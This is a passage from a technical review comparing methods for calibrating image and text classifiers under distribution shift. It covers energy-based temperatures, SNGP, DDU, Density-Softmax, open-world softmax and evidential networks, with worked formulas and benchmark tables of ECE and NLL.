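$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

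Here $q(x)$ is the share of calibration images with confidence no higher than that of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted to familiar images. Shifted images tend to have lower confidence, so they get higher temperatures without any outliers. The table gives ECE for a ViT-B/16 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images:

| Corruption strength | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | HFE | Quantile-adaptive |
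|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.85 | 5.44 | **3.35** |
| 3 | 22.55 | 19.92 | 9.42 | **5.42** |
| 5 | 32.96 | 29.27 | 15.62 | **9.89** |

HFE is probably Kim and Kwon's method, since the initials fit "Helmholtz free energy", a name they use for the energy score. This is uncertain because Chakraborty and colleagues describe HFE as needing samples from every new target domain, whereas Kim and Kwon use one fixed set of unrelated images. If it is the same method, energy with outlier data did worse than a calibrator that uses only confidence and had no outlier data.

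The comparison does not include temperature scaling with outliers, and its ordinary temperature scaling looks weak. On clean CIFAR-100 images, ordinary temperature scaling lowered this network's ECE only from 10.79 to 9.43. Guo and colleagues saw a far larger reduction on the same dataset, though with a different network. The difference is large enough to make the size of the new method's advantage uncertain.

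More flexible calibrators do not always transfer better. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) studies shifts like the one in Living17, where the broad classes stay the same but the subtypes are new. Temperature scaling fitted to known subtypes reduced ECE on new ones by 18% to 57%, but ECE was still 7 to 17 points higher than on known subtypes. On Living17, vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant, had an ECE of 25.3 on new subtypes, against 19.6 for a single temperature. An energy-based temperature adds only two fitted numbers and two curves, so it may overfit less, but it also assumes that patterns in the calibration data will hold elsewhere.

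*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, with dozens of calibrators and nearly 2,000 experiments, but it covers only familiar data and includes no energy-based method. It also tests whether calibrators benefit from raw logits, which retain the common offset that softmax discards. Temperature scaling cannot use that offset, but vector scaling can, and so can matrix scaling, which also lets each class's new logit depend on the other classes' logits. On familiar images, neither vector nor matrix scaling did significantly better with raw logits than with log-probabilities, which lack the offset.

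Berta and colleagues also found that methods that sort predictions into bins can do well on ECE while making the Brier score worse, so they rank calibrators by proper scoring rules. Kim and Kwon compare their method with other calibrators using ECE and related calibration errors, which cannot rule out a worse Brier score. Roschewitz and colleagues also measured the Brier score, and temperature scaling with outliers did at least as well as energy on that measure too.

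## How does energy compare with other single-network methods?

The calibrators in the previous section leave a trained network as it is. Other methods change the training, the last layer or both, so that a single network becomes less confident as its inputs become less familiar. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, derive a target for such methods. (They are not the group that introduced the energy score.) If $w(x)$ is the probability that the input comes from the same source as the training data, the prediction should be

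$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\, p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's own probability and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one of them 0.99, but the input has only a 30% chance of being familiar. The rule gives 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.37.

This rule minimises the worst-case Brier score over the labels that unfamiliar inputs could have. It is better suited to images of new classes, such as teapots, than to blurred images of known classes, such as dogs. If a network still classifies 80% of blurred photographs correctly and $w$ is zero for all of them, the rule gives each a confidence of 10%, which is 70 percentage points below the network's accuracy.

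The main methods differ in how they measure unfamiliarity and in what they do with the measurement:

| Method | Sign of unfamiliarity | Effect on the probabilities | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-derived variance | Energy of the logits | Adds noise to the logits | Random draws from the logits |
| SNGP | Distance from the training data in feature space | Shrinks the logits and adds noise | Constrained training and a new last layer |
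| Deep deterministic uncertainty | Low density of the features | None | Constrained training and one covariance matrix per class |
| Density-Softmax | Low density of the features | Shrinks the logits | A density model and retraining of the last layer |
| Open-world softmax | Probability of an extra class | Takes probability from the known classes | Artificial features during training |
| Joint energy-based training | None at prediction time | Acts through the trained weights | Artificial images or texts during training |
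| Evidential networks | Low total evidence | Depends on the version | A different training loss |

### SNGP: variance from distance

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu, Lin and colleagues averages the softmax over noisy logits, as the method with energy-derived variance does. But SNGP's variance comes from the distance between the input's features and those of the training images.

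The last layer is a Gaussian process, which predicts by comparing an input with the training data. The similarity of two feature vectors a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2}$. To avoid comparing each input with every training image, SNGP approximates this similarity with a list of 1,024 random cosine features, $\Phi$. The variance of logit $k$ is then

$$v_k = \Phi^\top \Sigma_k \Phi, \qquad \Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\Phi_i \Phi_i^\top$$

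where the sum runs over the training images and $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$. Each training image reduces the variance in the direction of its own features, so the variance stays high in directions that the training data do not cover.

The logits themselves also shrink with distance, as a simplified example shows. Suppose all the training images lie at one point in feature space, where the two logits are 2 and −2 and each has a variance of 0.1. With exact similarities, the gap between the logits at distance $d$ is $4e^{-d^2/2}$ and the variance of each is $1 - 0.9e^{-d^2}$. The last column uses the two-class formula from earlier:

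| Distance | Logit gap | Variance | Confidence without noise | Confidence with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.67 | 0.919 | 0.877 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.632 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.511 | 0.508 |

Confidence here falls to chance mostly because the logits shrink. The variance never exceeds 1. Energy-derived variance has no such limit, but it leaves the original logits unchanged, and they can grow as fast as the noise.

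Distance in feature space is useful only if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. SNGP encourages this with spectral normalisation, the constraint on each layer that Willette and colleagues later adopted. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested both parts separately on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
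| Ordinary | 2.3 | 15.3 | 1.06 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.5 | 17.8 | 1.31 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 2.9 | 17.5 | 1.38 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0.94 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | **1.0** | **8.7** | **0.82** | 38.1 |

Neither part of SNGP helped on its own, but together they cut calibration error on corrupted images by about two fifths without raising it on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, however, the Gaussian process alone lowered the corrupted ECE from 23.9 to 16.6. SNGP lowered it to 11.7, below the ensemble's 13.8, although the ensemble had the better NLL (2.28 against 2.63). The baselines did not include temperature scaling, which might have given some of the same improvement with much less effort.

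### Feature density, apart from the softmax or inside it

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) gives the user two numbers. The softmax measures how ambiguous an input is among the known classes, and a separate density measures how common its features are. DDU gets the density by fitting one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images, and its network also uses spectral normalisation.

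This density is closely related to energy. Suppose for simplicity that all classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant, the log-density of features $f$ under class $k$, which has centre $\mu_k$, is

$$f^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2} f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$$

An ordinary last layer can represent the first two terms, because they are linear in $f$. The third is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and ordinary training has no reason to learn it. A density model includes it. In one dimension, with centres at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the difference is large:

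| Feature | Confidence | Energy, linear logits | Energy, with the third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical) | 0.9997 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 (weak) | 0.88 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 (extreme) | 1.0000 | −18.0 | 32.0 |

Both energies flag the weak feature, which is the kind that unfamiliar images usually produce, but only the energy with the third term flags the extreme feature.

Mukhoti keeps the density separate from the softmax because the settings that classify best are not those that describe the features best. He also trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the SVHN house numbers. The spread of the softmax probabilities varied considerably between networks, so a single network's softmax is an unreliable guide to how unfamiliar an image is. Keeping the density separate leaves the class probabilities as overconfident as before, unless the user recalibrates them or combines them with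 the density.

Bui and Liu (2023), in *Density-Softmax*, combine them directly. They first train a classifier as usual. They then freeze its features, fit a density model called a normalising flow to them, and rescale the density to lie between 0 and 1. Finally, they retrain the last layer with every logit multiplied by this density, $d(x)$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{d(x) z_k}}{\sum_j e^{d(x) z_j}}$$

Multiplying the logits by the density $d(x)$ is temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/d(x)$ for each input. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.965 at a density of 1 and 0.576 at a density of 0.25. If the density falls exponentially with distance, as a Gaussian's does, the decay outweighs any linear or quadratic growth in the logits, and confidence falls to chance as distance increases.

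The rescaling matters because densities in hundreds of dimensions can differ by enormous factors. If the rescaled densities of most shifted images were near zero, the network would assign nearly equal probabilities to every class for all of those images, including the ones it could classify correctly. Density-Softmax therefore has a scale problem like the one the variance divisor poses for energy.

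Bui and Liu prove that the method satisfies the rule at the start of this section, but they assume that the density is near 1 on familiar inputs and near 0 on unfamiliar ones. They also state that the method cannot increase the ECE of a network whose confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin. A perfectly calibrated network is a counterexample. It meets that condition, but any density below 1 lowers its confidence below its accuracy and so increases its ECE, unless retraining the last layer compensates.

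### An extra class for the unfamiliar

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, add a class for unfamiliar inputs and give it its own logit, $u$. The known classes' exponentials add up to $e^{-E}$, so the extra class has probability

$$p_{\text{extra}} = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{-E}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E + u)}}$$

If $u$ were the same for every input, this would be an energy detector with a gradual threshold at $E = -u$. In Liu, Owens and colleagues' energy paper, the photograph has an energy of −11.19 and the house number has an energy of −7.11. With $u = 9$, the extra class gets a probability of 0.10 for the photograph, which lowers the confidence in the highest-scoring known class from 1.0 to 0.90. For the house number, the extra class gets 0.87, and that confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.13. With the extra logit, the common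 offset of the other logits affects the probabilities, because raising them all together takes probability from the extra class.

Wang and colleagues have the network compute $u$ for each input instead of fixing it. They have no real examples of the extra class, so they generate feature vectors during training. They start from random features, adjust them in 100 small steps towards features that the network currently scores as familiar, and then train the network to put the results in the extra class. The usual loss on real images trains the network to keep those images out of the extra class, so it should end up scoring only features like theirs as familiar.

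Their results on familiar images also include joint energy-based training, which Grathwohl and colleagues developed. The figures are ECEs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 6.30 | 19.1 | 25.2 |
| Joint energy-based training | 3.30 | 2.46 | 5.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.10 | 2.50 | 4.80 |
| DBLE, a distance-based method | **1.50** | 1.10 | 3.60 |
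| Open-world softmax | 1.57 | **1.08** | **3.45** |

Open-world softmax was better calibrated than temperature scaling on all three datasets, but its advantage depends on the weight of the extra term in the loss. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 3.37, slightly worse than temperature scaling's. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was generally better calibrated than joint training and the ordinary network, but temperature scaling was not tested.

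Wang and colleagues also mixed the CIFAR-100 test images with images of house numbers, counted every answer on a house number as wrong, and kept only predictions with a confidence above 0.75. The accuracy of these predictions was 26.9% for the ordinary network, 30.8% for joint training and 32.7% for open-world softmax, so about two thirds of open-world softmax's confident predictions were still wrong.

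### Joint training on images and text

In these image tests, joint training improved greatly on the ordinary softmax but little or not at all on temperature scaling, which fits only one number. Joint training is also slow, because the model must generate images throughout training. In their own method, Wang and colleagues generated late-layer features instead of pixels, partly because this cut the time for a training step from 25 seconds to 2.4.

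Joint training is more attractive when labelled data are scarce, because it needs no held-out examples. He et al. applied joint training to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on nine test sets from GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tasks. For each real text, they usually generated eight artificial ones by masking 40% of the words and filling the gaps with another language model.

| Method | Data for calibration | Average ECE |
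|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 10.2 |
| Temperature scaling | training set | 9.6 |
| Joint training with the usual energy | none | 6.3 |
| Temperature scaling | held-out set | 7.2 |
| Scaling-binning calibrator | held-out set | **5.2** |

Joint training was clearly the best of these methods when no held-out data was available, and it did not reduce average accuracy. The scaling-binning calibrator, which fits a smooth curve and then sorts its outputs into bins, did even better when held-out data was available.

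These tests use text similar to the training data, so they provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift. He and colleagues did find that the model became less confident on high-energy film reviews. Its confidence fell from 0.994 to 0.655 for a review with an energy of −7.57, but only from 0.999 to 0.998 for one with an energy of −9.37. The pattern did not appear on every dataset, so it cannot fully explain the better calibration.

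### Energy as evidence

Evidential networks predict a distribution over probability vectors, usually a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, which one can think of as an amount of evidence. With $\alpha_0$ as their sum, the average probability of class $k$ is $m_k = \alpha_k / \alpha_0$, and its variance is

$$\frac{m_k (1 - m_k)}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

More total evidence, or concentration, therefore means less spread around the same average. If the evidence for each class is the exponential of its logit, then

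$$\alpha_0 = \sum_k e^{z_k} = e^{-E}, \qquad E = -\log \alpha_0$$

The average probabilities are the ordinary softmax probabilities, and energy is the negative logarithm of the concentration, or total evidence. The total evidence is about 72,400 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and about 1,200 for the house-number image.

This reading does not soften any prediction by itself. The average probability for the house number is still 0.99, and energy affects only the spread around it. Some evidential networks also give every class a starting count of 1, and then the average does change:

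$$\frac{1 + e^{z_k}}{K + e^{-E}} = w\,p_k + (1 - w)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{-E}}{e^{-E} + K}$$

This has the same form as Liu, Lin and colleagues' rule. The weight on equal probabilities, $1 - w$, also equals the probability that an open-world softmax with a fixed extra logit of $\log K$ would give its extra class. But for the house number, the total evidence is 1,200 and the starting counts add up to only ten, so the weight on equal probabilities is only 0.8%. The formula helps only if training makes the total evidence small on unfamiliar inputs, and the usual classification loss does not do that.

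### Do evidential networks measure uncertainty?

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that the spread of the Dirichlet does not measure what the network has yet to learn. They show that several evidential losses, despite different motivations, amount to fitting the same target. For each labelled example, the target is a count of 1 for every class plus $\nu$ for the labelled one, where $\nu$ is a number the developer chooses. Averaged over the possible labels of an input, the best fit is

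$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,p(k \mid x)$$

Suppose the true probabilities for an input are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\nu = 100$, the ideal evidence is 81, 16 and 6, which adds up to 103. Raising $\nu$ to 1,000 raises the total to 1,003 without any new information about the input. The target is also the same whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. Uncertainty due to limited data ought to shrink as data accumulate, but in experiments the networks' estimates of it stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even while accuracy improved.

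They argue that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors. Training pushes total evidence towards a high value on familiar inputs and, in versions that use outlier data, towards $K$ on the outliers. The corresponding energy targets are about $-\log \nu$ and $-\log K$, so a larger $\nu$ leaves more room between the two groups, which explains why it always improved detection in their CIFAR-10 tests. The two targets play the same role as the two margins in Liu, Owens and colleagues' energy fine-tuning.

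Developers of evidential networks do not appear to have published a direct reply. Their original, practical argument was that one pass through one network gives both a prediction and a warning signal that detects OOD inputs well. Shen and colleagues accept that such networks can be efficient detectors. They object to the spread of the Dirichlet, not its average. In the example with $\nu = 100$, the average probabilities are 0.79, 0.16 and 0.06, close to the true ones, so an evidential network can in principle give well-calibrated class probabilities even if its spread means little.

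*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) uses the link with energy to train a network that estimates several kinds of uncertainty without outlier data, and reports that the network detects a range of unfamiliar inputs. The thesis also finds that energy-based models are not inherently better detectors than other density estimators.

Shen and colleagues address this by training several models on different subsets of the data and then teaching one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. The network's spread then represents how much those models disagree. These networks detected both OOD images and mistakes better than ordinary evidential ones, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes little compute, but training requires all the extra models.

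Ordinary evidential networks also did poorly in a larger test from November 2026. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. When each method could decline to answer the cases it was least sure about, two evidential methods did consistently worse than the ordinary network. They were also among the worst at detecting far-OOD images, where ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network. These tests measure how well a method ranks inputs, not how calibrated its probabilities are.

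### Direct comparisons under shift

Only one set of experiments appears to compare energy-derived variance with SNGP and DDU. Willette and colleagues adapted both to few-shot learning by replacing the last layer with distances to class centres. The table gives their results for tasks with five classes and five examples per class. The "Shifted" averages include both clean and corrupted images.

| Method | Omniglot, shifted: ECE | Omniglot, shifted: NLL | MiniImageNet, shifted: ECE | MiniImageNet, shifted: NLL | MiniImageNet, clean: ECE |
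|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot DDU | 27.84 | 10.95 | 27.13 | 2.18 | **3.46** |
| Few-shot SNGP | 29.26 | 2.53 | 25.96 | 1.89 | 4.06 |
| Energy-derived variance, diagonal model | **5.87** | **1.01** | **15.57** | **1.63** | 8.32 |

The differences under shift are large, but the table is not a fair test of energy against distance, because it compares one method that softens its predictions on unfamiliar inputs with two that do not. Willette and colleagues removed the noise from their version of SNGP because it led to "a severe performance decrease", and used the distances alone to make predictions. DDU's density never affects its probabilities.

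The adaptation of DDU may also be faulty. On three toy problems its AUROC was between 7% and 18%, so reversing its score would have made it a good detector. Few-shot SNGP separated familiar from unseen MiniImageNet classes better than the energy model did (an AUPR of 0.69 against 0.60), but its probabilities on the unseen classes were worse.

Bui and Liu compared Density-Softmax with SNGP more fairly, testing both on the same networks, along with an ensemble of four. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Density-Softmax had the lowest ECE (10.2, against 23.9 for the ordinary network) and the lowest NLL. On corrupted ImageNet images, its ECE was 0.3 points higher than those of SNGP and the ensemble. Density-Softmax took about as long per image as an ordinary network and had about a quarter of the ensemble's parameters. Bui and Liu scored DDU only before recalibration and did not include temperature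 scaling, so their results do not show how much a simple calibrator would have narrowed the gap.

No published study seems to compare energy-derived variance with Density-Softmax, open-world softmax or the full version of SNGP. Results from separate papers cannot substitute for a direct comparison, because the networks, datasets and baselines differ.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested SNGP, DDU and other deterministic methods on corrupted photographs and on street scenes, some from a driving simulator. The methods detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated under both artificial and realistic shifts. Calibration here means how closely a method's uncertainty follows the network's accuracy, not the ECE.

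That difference in definition can reconcile their result with SNGP's low ECE, because a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Distance from the training data may not separate them either, since a blur can move two images equally far from the data but make the prediction wrong for only one of them.

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, likewise say that such distances capture only part of the uncertainty about a model. A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important. SNGP's probabilities depend on both, through the variance and the size of the logits. Probabilities from energy-derived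 variance also depend on both, but energy is a good substitute for distance only when the logits are themselves distances.

### When a larger model matters more

When it is practical to use several models, the choice among single-network methods matters less. An ensemble had the best ECE and NLL in the CIFAR-10 table above, on both clean and corrupted images, and ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best overall results in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests.

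Using a newer pretrained network can also matter more than the choice of calibrator. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler found that recent networks were underconfident on familiar data, but that after recalibration they still had a lower ECE than older ones, even under severe shift. Recalibration could also worsen calibration, however. For EVA, one of the recent networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest strength of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. Calibrators worsened calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with a moderate shift.
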